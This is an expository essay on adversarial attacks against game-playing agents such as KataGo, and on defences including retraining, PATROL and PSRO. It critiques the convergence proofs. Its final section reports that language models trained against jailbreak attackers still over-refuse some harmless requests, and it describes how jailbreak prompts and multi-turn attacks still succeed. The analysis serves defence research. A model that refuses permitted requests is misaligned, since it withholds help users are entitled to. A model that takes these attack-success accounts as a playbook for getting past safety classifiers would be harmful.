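A developer who finds an attacker that beats their agent can train the agent further against it. This defence, adversarial retraining, comes from image classification, where developers add misleading images to the training data. The attacker's policy stays fixed while the victim trains, the reverse of the original attack. The victim usually learns to win. But once retraining ends, the victim's policy is fixed again, so anyone can train a new attacker against it.

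Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, using the same training procedure as for the attack. They trained one copy of the runner only against the adversarial policy. They trained another against either the adversarial policy or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. Against both copies, the adversarial policy's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10 per cent.

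The copy that trained only against the adversarial policy lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The other copy did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games against it, up from 48 per cent against the original runner. (The paper also gives the two starting figures as 86 and 47 per cent.) Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that are useful against a normal opponent but easy for an attacker to manipulate.

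They then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and also beat the original runner. They did this by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had confused it from a distance. Gleave and colleagues take this change of method as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that work by confusion, and that repeated retraining might protect against a wider range. That is possible, but the retrained runners still lost most of their games against the new attackers.

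### The matching-pennies cycle

If one round of retraining isn't enough, a developer might alternate attack and defence until neither side improves. Guo and colleagues, who developed PATROL, show that this can fail even in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The victim wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't.

Let $p$ be the probability that the victim shows heads and $q$ the probability that the attacker does. The victim's average payoff is

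$$V(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If the victim shows heads with probability $p$, the attacker does best to show heads every time when $p < 1/2$ and tails every time when $p > 1/2$. The victim's best response is to copy the attacker. The victim's exploitability is $|2p-1|$, which is zero only when it plays both sides equally often. A victim that starts at $p = 0.4$, for example, has an exploitability of $0.2$.

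| Round | Victim's chance of heads | Attacker's best response | Victim's payoff against it | Victim's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Always heads | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | Always tails | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Always heads | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Always tails | −1 | 1 |

The two players switch between heads and tails forever. Each retraining raises the victim's payoff against the targeted attacker to the maximum of +1, but the victim ends up five times as exploitable as it was before the first retraining. Even a victim that starts at the unexploitable policy, $p = 1/2$, will move away from it if it retrains against an attacker who always shows heads.

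The problem remains when training moves a policy gradually, as real training does, instead of jumping to a best response. With $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, the payoff is $xy$ and the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, $x$ becomes $x + \eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y - \eta x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, then grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step, so the players spiral outwards until one of them reaches a pure strategy.

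Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of alternating retraining in four larger games: a toy game with continuous actions, *You Shall Not Pass*, Pong and StarCraft II. The policies did not settle in any of them, which shows that a developer can't count on the process stopping by itself. They might still have settled after more rounds, and policies might become harder to exploit even while they keep changing.

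### Why wins over the latest opponent need not add up

The cycle is possible because "beats" is not transitive in matching pennies. The round-2 victim, which always shows tails, beats the round-1 attacker but loses every game to the round-0 attacker. Guo and colleagues point out that a chain of such wins doesn't imply that the latest victim can beat an older attacker, or that it is stronger than the previous victim.

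Retraining raises the victim's value against one attacker and may lower it against others. The victim is less exploitable only if its lowest value across all attackers has gone up, and its win rate against the latest attacker doesn't measure that.

Keeping old attackers in the training mix prevents some of the forgetting, but the result depends on how the victim weighs them. Against an equal mix of "always heads" and "always tails", every victim policy averages zero, including always showing heads, so maximising the average gives the victim no reason to randomise. Maximising the worse of its two scores leads it to show heads with probability $p = 1/2$. In matching pennies this protects the victim against every attacker, because every attacker is a mixture of those two. Nobody can draw up such a complete list for a humanoid robot, so a victim may do well against every attacker found so far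 and still lose to the next one.

### The attack on KataGo

The largest test of adversarial retraining comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go should be a favourable case for the defender. The players alternate and see the whole board, so an optimal player does not need to randomise, unlike in matching pennies. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that the attacker can only make legal moves and that Go programs are far better than any human. The simulated robots were below human level, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor general play.

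KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. It learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead before each move. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search, the version they attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

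The attacker trained against KataGo has more access than the one in the robot experiments. It can run KataGo's network on any position, though it can't read the weights. During its own search it uses that network to predict KataGo's replies. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. A randomly initialised attacker would lose every game to the finished program, so it starts against an early, weaker version. As its win rate rises, it faces later versions and then KataGo with more search.

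The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days to train on Nvidia V100 processors, 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

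Repeating the attack against this patched version produced a very different policy. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human would capture the small group inside the ring first. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

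| KataGo's search, visits per move | Games | Cyclic attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. Even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker's true win rate is very likely at least one half. The measured rate is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games.

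Wang and colleagues put the training compute at 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues later revised the share to 10 per cent because they estimated that KataGo had used more compute.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues contrast this loop with an earlier theory that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The theory might still hold among strong players, since the attacker is not a strong player. But a defender also has to worry about weak players that have found a way to beat its agent.

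### The same weakness in other programs

The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a policy that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against them. Its search was also at a disadvantage because it predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

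People can carry out the attack more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the game records and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. So an attacker doesn't need access to a closed program if an open one shares its weakness.

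### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022 KataGo's official training run added hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and used them to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits of search per move.

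Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received over three times as much of this retraining. They found a new cyclic attack and a "gift" attack, which involves no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

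KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91 per cent to 0 per cent with 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's had dropped from 65 per cent to 3 per cent with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the May 2023 attacker and trained it against the new version for 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train that version. The retrained attacker builds a larger, oblong ring and wins three games in four.

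For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the updated victim. The final victim remained clearly superhuman, though it lost 66 per cent of games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

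With a modest amount of search, each victim usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The attackers also tended to beat all the earlier victims. Both sides therefore seemed to be getting stronger rather than cycling as in matching pennies, but the ninth attacker still beat the ninth victim. Every attack in the series used a ring, with changes to its size, its position or the stones inside it. A person who understood one attack would almost certainly know how to stop the others, but the network didn't generalise in this way.

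The third defence tested an explanation for this failure. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

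The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against this transformer-based program at 512 visits, and a version trained further against the program won far more. The weakness appeared early in the program's training and did not appear to fade as the program got stronger. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better, and mention another group's hybrid network that handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional one but was still vulnerable.

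The table gives the results of new attackers against each defended version. The last column also counts the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended version | New attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
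| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | From an early version of the original attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
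| Nine rounds | From the finished original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure looks enormous because the program itself was cheap to train, at 563 GPU-days. The attacker's additional training took 409.

Pelrine could copy several of these attacks by hand. He beat the transformer program at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest target. Against the December 2023 KataGo, the large ring worked on his third attempt at 4,096 visits, while the cyclic attack designed for that version took him over 20 attempts at 512. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo was limited to a single visit, and he failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

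### What a higher price for the attacker is worth

Defenders of retraining can fairly reply that it is useful if it makes attacks require a lot of compute, even if it cannot make them impossible. The Go results support part of this. Before any retraining, an attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker that started from this one and trained against the nine-round victim won only 5 per cent at the same number of visits, after 2,434 GPU-days in total. The attacker that started from an early version reached 4 per cent after 1,401 GPU-days and had stopped improving.

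The ninth attacker, which won 59 per cent of those games, took 7,337 GPU-days including everything it built on, or 3.3 times the original amount. For the May 2024 KataGo the total was 3,671, or 1.7 times. These ratios are rough because each figure covers the training of a finished attacker, not just the training needed to first win half the games. They also assume starting from nothing, whereas someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only 293 more GPU-days to attack the May 2024 version, compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues attribute this drop to a shorter training curriculum and to luck, and doubt that the newer KataGo was easier to exploit.

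All of these figures are upper bounds on the compute an attack needs. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute with which anyone could train an attacker that reaches a given win rate while using no more compute per move than the program does. An experiment can show that a certain amount of training compute is enough, but it can't rule out a better method that needs less. Even the claim that retraining increased the compute needed compares one upper bound with another, though it's reasonable to believe it for attackers who use this particular method.

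The ninth attacker won most of its games against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, while two other attackers won only 4 and 5 per cent. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only those two, the victim would have looked nearly safe at that level. Likewise, the attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the victims they trained on, but the ninth attacker later beat those victims too. A flat training curve is also weak evidence that a victim is safe, because the original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

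Whether the extra effort of training a successful attacker deters anyone depends on how often they have to repeat it. Many people can use the same attacker, and some will learn its strategy by watching it play. It may also work against systems it never trained against. The ninth attacker, for example, won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which was new to it. Retraining is more useful when attackers are few, have small budgets, and can't practise against the exact version they will face.

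Over the nine rounds, retraining the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114. A defender who wants to stay ahead has to do both, because it must discover attacks before it can learn to stop them. Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, and recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack, or using training methods that aim for an equilibrium.

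Training against a larger collection of attackers would probably help, but the defender cannot tell when the collection is large enough. After nine rounds, the victim could beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but those results gave no upper bound on how well the next attacker could do.

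## Defence by training towards a Nash equilibrium

Retraining protects a victim against attackers that the defender has already found. Guo and colleagues designed PATROL to protect the victim against every attacker by training towards the game's Nash equilibrium. PATROL trains policies for both players at once, so a developer can release either as the victim.

### Why an equilibrium policy has the best worst case

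A developer who freezes and releases a policy moves first, and the attacker then picks a best response. The most that the victim can guarantee in this order is the maximin value:

$$\underline{v} = \max_{\pi_\nu}\min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$$

If the attacker had to commit first, the victim could guarantee itself the minimax value, $\bar v = \min_{\pi_\alpha}\max_{\pi_\nu} V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so $\underline v \leq \bar v$. In matching pennies without randomisation, $\underline v = -1$ and $\bar v = +1$, because the player who moves second sees the other's coin and wins.

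At an equilibrium $(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha^*)$, neither player gains by deviating alone, which gives

$$\bar v \;\leq\; \max_{\pi_\nu} V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^*) \;=\; V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*) \;=\; \min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha) \;\leq\; \underline v$$

Since $\underline v$ cannot exceed $\bar v$, all five terms equal a common value $v$. The equilibrium victim guarantees $v$, and no other frozen policy can guarantee more. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, and Shapley extended this in 1953 to discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions.

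The victim gets the same guarantee from every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. If training finds only an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, then $V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*)$ is at least $v - \varepsilon$, and the strongest attacker can lower it by at most another $\varepsilon$. The victim's worst case is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of $v$, the best attainable.

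None of this makes $v$ high. Guo and colleagues say that their lower bound varies between games and that they cannot promise a particular win rate. In *You Shall Not Pass*, for example, PATROL's policy for one player wins only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's policy for the other. If these two policies were an exact equilibrium, no policy for the weaker side could guarantee a win rate above 24 per cent.

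### How PATROL trains both players

In matching pennies, simultaneous gradient steps make the players spiral away from the equilibrium, because each player responds to the other's current strategy. PATROL builds on a family of optimisation methods that use a stronger opponent instead. One of these is the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976. In this method, each player works out what the opponent's strategy would be after its next step and responds to that.

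Write the payoff as $xy$ again, with the victim choosing $x$ to raise it and the attacker choosing $y$ to lower it. With step size $\eta$, the victim expects the attacker to move to $y - \eta x$, and the attacker expects the victim to move to $x + \eta y$. The updates are

$$x' = x + \eta(y - \eta x), \qquad y' = y - \eta(x + \eta y)$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. This factor is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so the players spiral inwards.

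PATROL finds its stronger opponents by searching a small population. It keeps $K$ pairs of policies, each with one policy for each player, and trains them as follows:

1. For the victim in pair $k$, find the attacker among all $K$ pairs that gives it the lowest value.
2. For the attacker in pair $k$, find the victim among all $K$ pairs that does best against it.
3. Hold the attacker from step 1 fixed and improve the victim in pair $k$ against it with several iterations of PPO.
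4. Hold the victim from step 2 fixed and improve the attacker in pair $k$ against it in the same way.
5. Play new episodes and update the value estimate for the pair.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for every pair, over many iterations.
7. Play every victim against every attacker and keep the strongest policy on each side.

PATROL estimates the value with a neural network, because it doesn't assume that the defender knows the transition rule. It plays $M$ episodes with a given pair, averages the discounted rewards that follow each state, and trains the network to predict these averages by minimising the squared error. One network serves both players, since the attacker's value is the negative of the victim's.

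To explain why this should approach an equilibrium, Guo and colleagues use the gap

$$E_k = V(\hat\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha^k) - V(\pi_\nu^k, \hat\pi_\alpha) \;\geq\; 0$$

where $\hat\pi_\nu$ and $\hat\pi_\alpha$ are the strongest opponents found in steps 1 and 2. Improving the attacker lowers the first term and improving the victim raises the second, so the gap shrinks. However, this holds only while the strongest opponents stay the same. The next iteration searches the population again, and the gap against the new opponents may be larger.

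The gap can also be zero when training has not reached an equilibrium. If every policy in the population always plays rock, rock is the strongest opponent available and $E_k = 0$, although paper would beat them all. With $K = 1$ the gap is always zero, because each policy has only one possible opponent.

### What the theorems state

Lemma 1 in the PATROL paper concerns the value estimate $V_\eta$ (the subscript refers to the network's weights). If

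$$M \geq \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{p}$$

then the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-p$. The constant $C$ depends on the range of the rewards. For returns between −1 and 1, the standard bound of this kind has $C = 2$, so an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many.

This calculation covers the sampling error for one pair of policies from one starting state. PATROL changes its policies throughout training, so a guarantee for the whole run would have to cover many estimates at once. Guo and colleagues rely on the universal approximation theorem to address the network's own error. The theorem shows that a large enough network can represent the value function, but not that training will find the right weights.

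Theorem 2 is the main result. It assumes a bounded learning rate and a smooth, differentiable $V_\eta$, and states that the policies PATROL learns satisfy

$$V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^*) - \varepsilon \;\leq\; V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*) \;\leq\; V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha) + \varepsilon$$

for all $\pi_\nu$ and $\pi_\alpha$, with $\varepsilon$ taken from Lemma 1. Guo and colleagues claim this even for games whose value function is neither convex nor concave. If the claim were true, it would be a very strong result, since gradient methods can normally get stuck at local solutions in such games.

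### A gap in the convergence proof

The proof tries to show that every update brings the policies closer to the equilibrium. Fix an opponent, write $V(\pi)$ for the victim's value against it, and let $g$ be the gradient of $V$ at the victim's current policy $\pi_i$. Guo and colleagues first derive a bound on a single update:

$$\langle g,\ \pi_{i+1}-\pi_i\rangle \;\leq\; V(\pi_{i+1}) - V(\pi_i)$$

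The left-hand side is the gain that the gradient predicts, so the bound means that each update gains at least that much. They then cite this inequality as the reason for a different one, which compares the current policy with the equilibrium policy $\pi_*$:

$$\langle g,\ \pi_i-\pi_*\rangle \;\leq\; V(\pi_i) - V(\pi_*)$$

The second inequality does not follow from the first, because a bound on one small step gives no information about a policy that may be far away. Rearranged, the second inequality becomes $V(\pi_*) \leq V(\pi_i) + \langle g, \pi_*-\pi_i\rangle$, which means that the value at the equilibrium policy never lies above the tangent at the current policy. Concavity would guarantee this, but the theorem is supposed to work without it.

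Assuming concavity would not fix the proof as written, because an update on a strictly concave function always gains less than the gradient predicts, which violates the first inequality. Both inequalities hold if the value is linear in the player's own policy, as in matching pennies. In a game with many steps, the value is generally not linear, because changing the policy also changes which states come up later.

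Two other steps of the proof need assumptions that the experiments do not clearly meet. The learning rate must stay below a limit proportional to the gap $E_k$, so no positive rate is allowed when the gap is zero. The proof also assumes that $K$ is large enough for the population to contain a true best response to the final policies, but the experiments used $K = 2$.

### The toy games

Guo and colleagues tested PATROL on matching pennies and on six games in which one player chooses a number $x$ to minimise a function $f(x,y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. PATROL reached the one equilibrium they list for each of the seven games, while each rival method converged in at most five of the 14 combinations of game and player.

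In the hardest of these games,

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2y^2x^3, \qquad x, y \in [-50, 50]$$

the listed equilibrium is $(6, 0)$, where $f = -108$. But if $y$ stays at 0, the minimising player can switch to $x = -50$ and get

$$f(-50, 0) = -125{,}000 - 22{,}500 = -147{,}500$$

The listed point is therefore only a local equilibrium, where the minimising player cannot gain by making a small change.

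The game has no equilibrium in which both players choose a single number, but it has one in which the minimising player randomises. That player chooses −50 or 50 with equal probability, and the other plays $y = 1/\sqrt 2$, about 0.71. The terms in $x^3$ then cancel on average, so $f$ averages $-9 \times 2{,}500 = -22{,}500$ whatever $y$ is, and the other player gains nothing by changing $y$. At $y = 1/\sqrt 2$, $f$ reduces to $-9x^2$, which is never below −22,500 on the allowed range, so the minimising player cannot do better either.

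| Policy | Player's aim | $f$ against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 6$ | Low $f$ | −108 |
| $x = -50$ or $50$, by a fair coin | Low $f$ | −22,500 |
| $y = 0$ | High $f$ | −147,500 |
| $y = 0.71$ | High $f$ | −22,500 |

Both players could guarantee themselves far more than PATROL's policies do. The choice $x = 6$ is the best single number for its player, but $y = 0$ is not. The function is smooth and its exact formula is known, so errors in estimating the value cannot explain the failure. PATROL ended at a point that violates the inequality in Theorem 2, even though Guo and colleagues present this game as one that confirms the theorem.

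The same game shows the gap in the proof. With $y = 0$, the minimising player's value is $-f = 9x^2 - x^3$. At $x = 1$ the value is 8 and the slope is 15, so the tangent there reaches $8 + 15 \times 5 = 83$ at $x = 6$. The actual value at $x = 6$ is 108, which the second inequality would rule out.

Another listed equilibrium, $(-4,-4)$, lies outside the printed range for $x$ of 0 to 50. This is probably a misprint. The listed points in the other four games with a formula are correct, so the toy results support PATROL in simple cases.

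### Six larger games

Nobody knows the equilibria of the four MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II, which are the larger games, so Guo and colleagues instead compared PATROL with self-play, averaging each result over four training runs. We can use the win rates they reported to partly check the equilibrium inequality. If PATROL's two policies formed an equilibrium, replacing player 1's policy with any other could not raise player 1's win rate, and replacing player 2's could not lower it.

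| Game | Player 1 from self-play, player 2 from PATROL | Both from PATROL | Player 1 from PATROL, player 2 from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 44% | 56% | 85% |
| *Sumo Humans* | 22% | 49% | 55% |
| *Sumo Ants* | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Pong | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| StarCraft II | 26% | 52% | 76% |

The order is right in every row, and also with two variants of self-play, one that trains against the strongest past policy and one that replaces PPO with an older algorithm. The self-play pairs fail the same check. In *You Shall Not Pass*, for example, player 1 from self-play wins 18 per cent of games against its self-play opponent, and switching player 1 to PATROL's policy raises this to 42 per cent.

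This is good evidence that PATROL's policies are closer to an equilibrium than those from self-play. But the check covers only a few alternative policies, and the inequality must hold for every possible one. The *Sumo Humans* figures are also hard to interpret, since the win rates reported for the two sides of one pairing add up to 132 per cent. At least one of those rates must include something besides outright wins, perhaps draws.

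Guo and colleagues then trained attackers against the finished victims, using Gleave and colleagues' attack and the one from Wu and colleagues that tries to change the victim's actions. In the MuJoCo games, each attacker trained for 30 million steps. Attackers won less often against PATROL's victims than against victims trained by self-play. On average, they also won less often against a PATROL victim than the opponent PATROL had trained alongside it did.

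The paper treats this last result as confirming the lower bound, but the result also shows that the attacks were too weak to test the bound properly. PATROL's own opponent beat the victim more often than the new attackers did, so the new attackers can't have been best responses. A best response would do at least as well as the opponent in every game, and no better if the victim and opponent were at an exact equilibrium.

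For each game, player and attack, Guo and colleagues ran a paired t-test between PATROL and the baseline that had best resisted the attack. In five of the six games, every p-value was 0.04 or lower. In *Sumo Ants*, the p-values were 0.95 and 0.53 for Gleave and colleagues' attack and 0.83 and 0.98 for the other attack, so there is no evidence that PATROL improved on the best baseline. Guo and colleagues point out that attacks rarely succeed in this game, which leaves little for a defence to improve.

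They also tried their own 2021 attack in a version of *You Shall Not Pass* with extra rewards during play. The differences were small. The attacker's final win rates appear to be 71 per cent against PATROL and 77 per cent against self-play when player 1 is the victim, and 23 and 29 per cent when player 2 is. A victim that loses 71 per cent of its games may still be playing close to the best possible for its side.

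Population size seems to matter less than one might expect from the proof. In *You Shall Not Pass*, PATROL's player 1 won 33 per cent of games against a self-play opponent with $K = 1$, 42 per cent with $K = 2$ and 44 per cent with $K = 3$. Player 2 won 81, 86 and 86 per cent. Two pairs may therefore give most of the practical benefit, but this test measures strength against one opponent, not exploitability.

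### Fictitious play and growing populations

Older methods for finding equilibria have sounder guarantees in small games. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In matching pennies, the players keep switching between heads and tails, but the long-run frequency of each approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

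Guo and colleagues report that fictitious play did not converge for the first player in matching pennies. If the final policies in their figure are the latest moves rather than the averages, the theory predicts this result, and it doesn't show that the method failed. They did not run fictitious play in the larger games, because it doesn't scale to them.

Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) builds a growing population of policies for the victim and the attacker. It plays every victim policy found so far against every attacker policy and records the results in a table. It then solves this table as a small game, which gives each side an equilibrium mixture of its existing policies. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to train a best response to each mixture, adds both responses to the population and repeats.

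Suppose PSRO starts matching pennies with both players always showing heads. The victim wins, so the attacker's best response is tails. Once the attacker adds tails to its population, the victim adds tails as well. The table now contains both moves for both players. Its solution is for both to play each move half the time, and neither can find a better response.

Unlike methods that only keep old attackers in the training mix, PSRO calculates how much weight each one should get. With exact best responses, it must eventually reach an equilibrium of a finite game, since it can add each deterministic policy only once. This may take impossibly long, because even a game with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies for each player. In practice, the best responses come from reinforcement learning, and the process may stop because the learner failed to find an attack that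 exists.

PATROL avoids the growing table by keeping $K$ fixed and training against one opponent at a time. It also returns a single policy for each player, which is easier to deploy than a mixture of many networks. Using a single policy isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a policy network can randomise its actions, but PATROL has no step that solves for the right mixture. Guo and colleagues did not compare PATROL with PSRO.

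### Equilibrium claims for language models

Several recent papers apply the same idea to language models. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender learns to answer them safely. Some methods use a separate model for each role, while others train one model to play both. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, treat safety training as such a game and suggest reusing the trained attacker to test models before release.

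In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee for their method, Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker chooses a prompt $y_A$, the defender responds with $y_D$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. Their theorem states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt.

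The proof uses both halves of the equilibrium inequality. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker who always sent this prompt would give the defender a payoff of −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must be at most −1. But the defender could get at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

This argument assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses at random. Suppose the defender's best reply to the attacker's best prompt is a refusal, so the game's value is 0. The defender could then answer some other prompt unsafely half the time and perfectly the other half. Its average score on that prompt would also be 0, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending it, and the two policies would remain in equilibrium.

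*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An optimal defender gives only the highest-scoring responses to each prompt. So if every prompt has at least one response that scores 0 or more, such as a refusal, every response the defender might give also scores at least 0.

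The proof doesn't depend on the attacker. A defender that maximises its reward on every possible prompt is safe by the reward model's standard, however it was trained. The attacker is there to find prompts on which the defender still falls short, and the theorem doesn't address how well it does this. Neither theorem covers the reward model's mistakes. In MAGIC's training, any response that a classifier called Qwen3Guard labels safe scores at least 0.5, and any it labels unsafe scores −0.5 or less, so a harmful answer that the classifier mislabels as safe is scored as safe.

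Neither paper proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and alternate between training the defender and the attacker, switching every 15 steps. Alternating training can cycle in matching pennies, so alternation alone doesn't ensure that the method converges.

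Self-RedTeam's actual training objective also includes rewards for following a set format and for keeping the intent of the original prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues interpret these rewards as approximate constraints on the two players and argue that the theorem still applies to the constrained game. But the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, and one of their constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. The argument still works under the additional assumptions that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt and that the attacker may keep repeating a single prompt.

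Self-RedTeam's training made models safer but left them far from an equilibrium of the game in the theorem, where the attacker may send any prompt. The defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100 per cent during training. Yet after training, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave harmful responses to 37 per cent of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a separate adversarial set, down from 74 per cent before. An attacker who sent those prompts would therefore do much better than the one the defender trained against.

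On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MAGIC reduced attack success from 70 to 20 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent on the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest. It was much less effective against X-Teaming, an attack carried out over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming tries ten strategies for each harmful request, and at least one worked for 95 per cent of requests before training and 85 per cent after. The theorem applies only to a single prompt and response.

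The evidence that playing the game causes these gains is mixed. With the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 27 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the defender was trained on fixed prompts. Wen and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark with the smaller model, where training against a frozen attacker reduced attack success to 13 per cent and full training reduced it to 20 per cent. However, the defender trained against the frozen attacker complied with only 81 per cent of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 94.5 per cent for the fully trained model. In that experiment, the adaptive attacker helped mainly by preventing excessive refusal.

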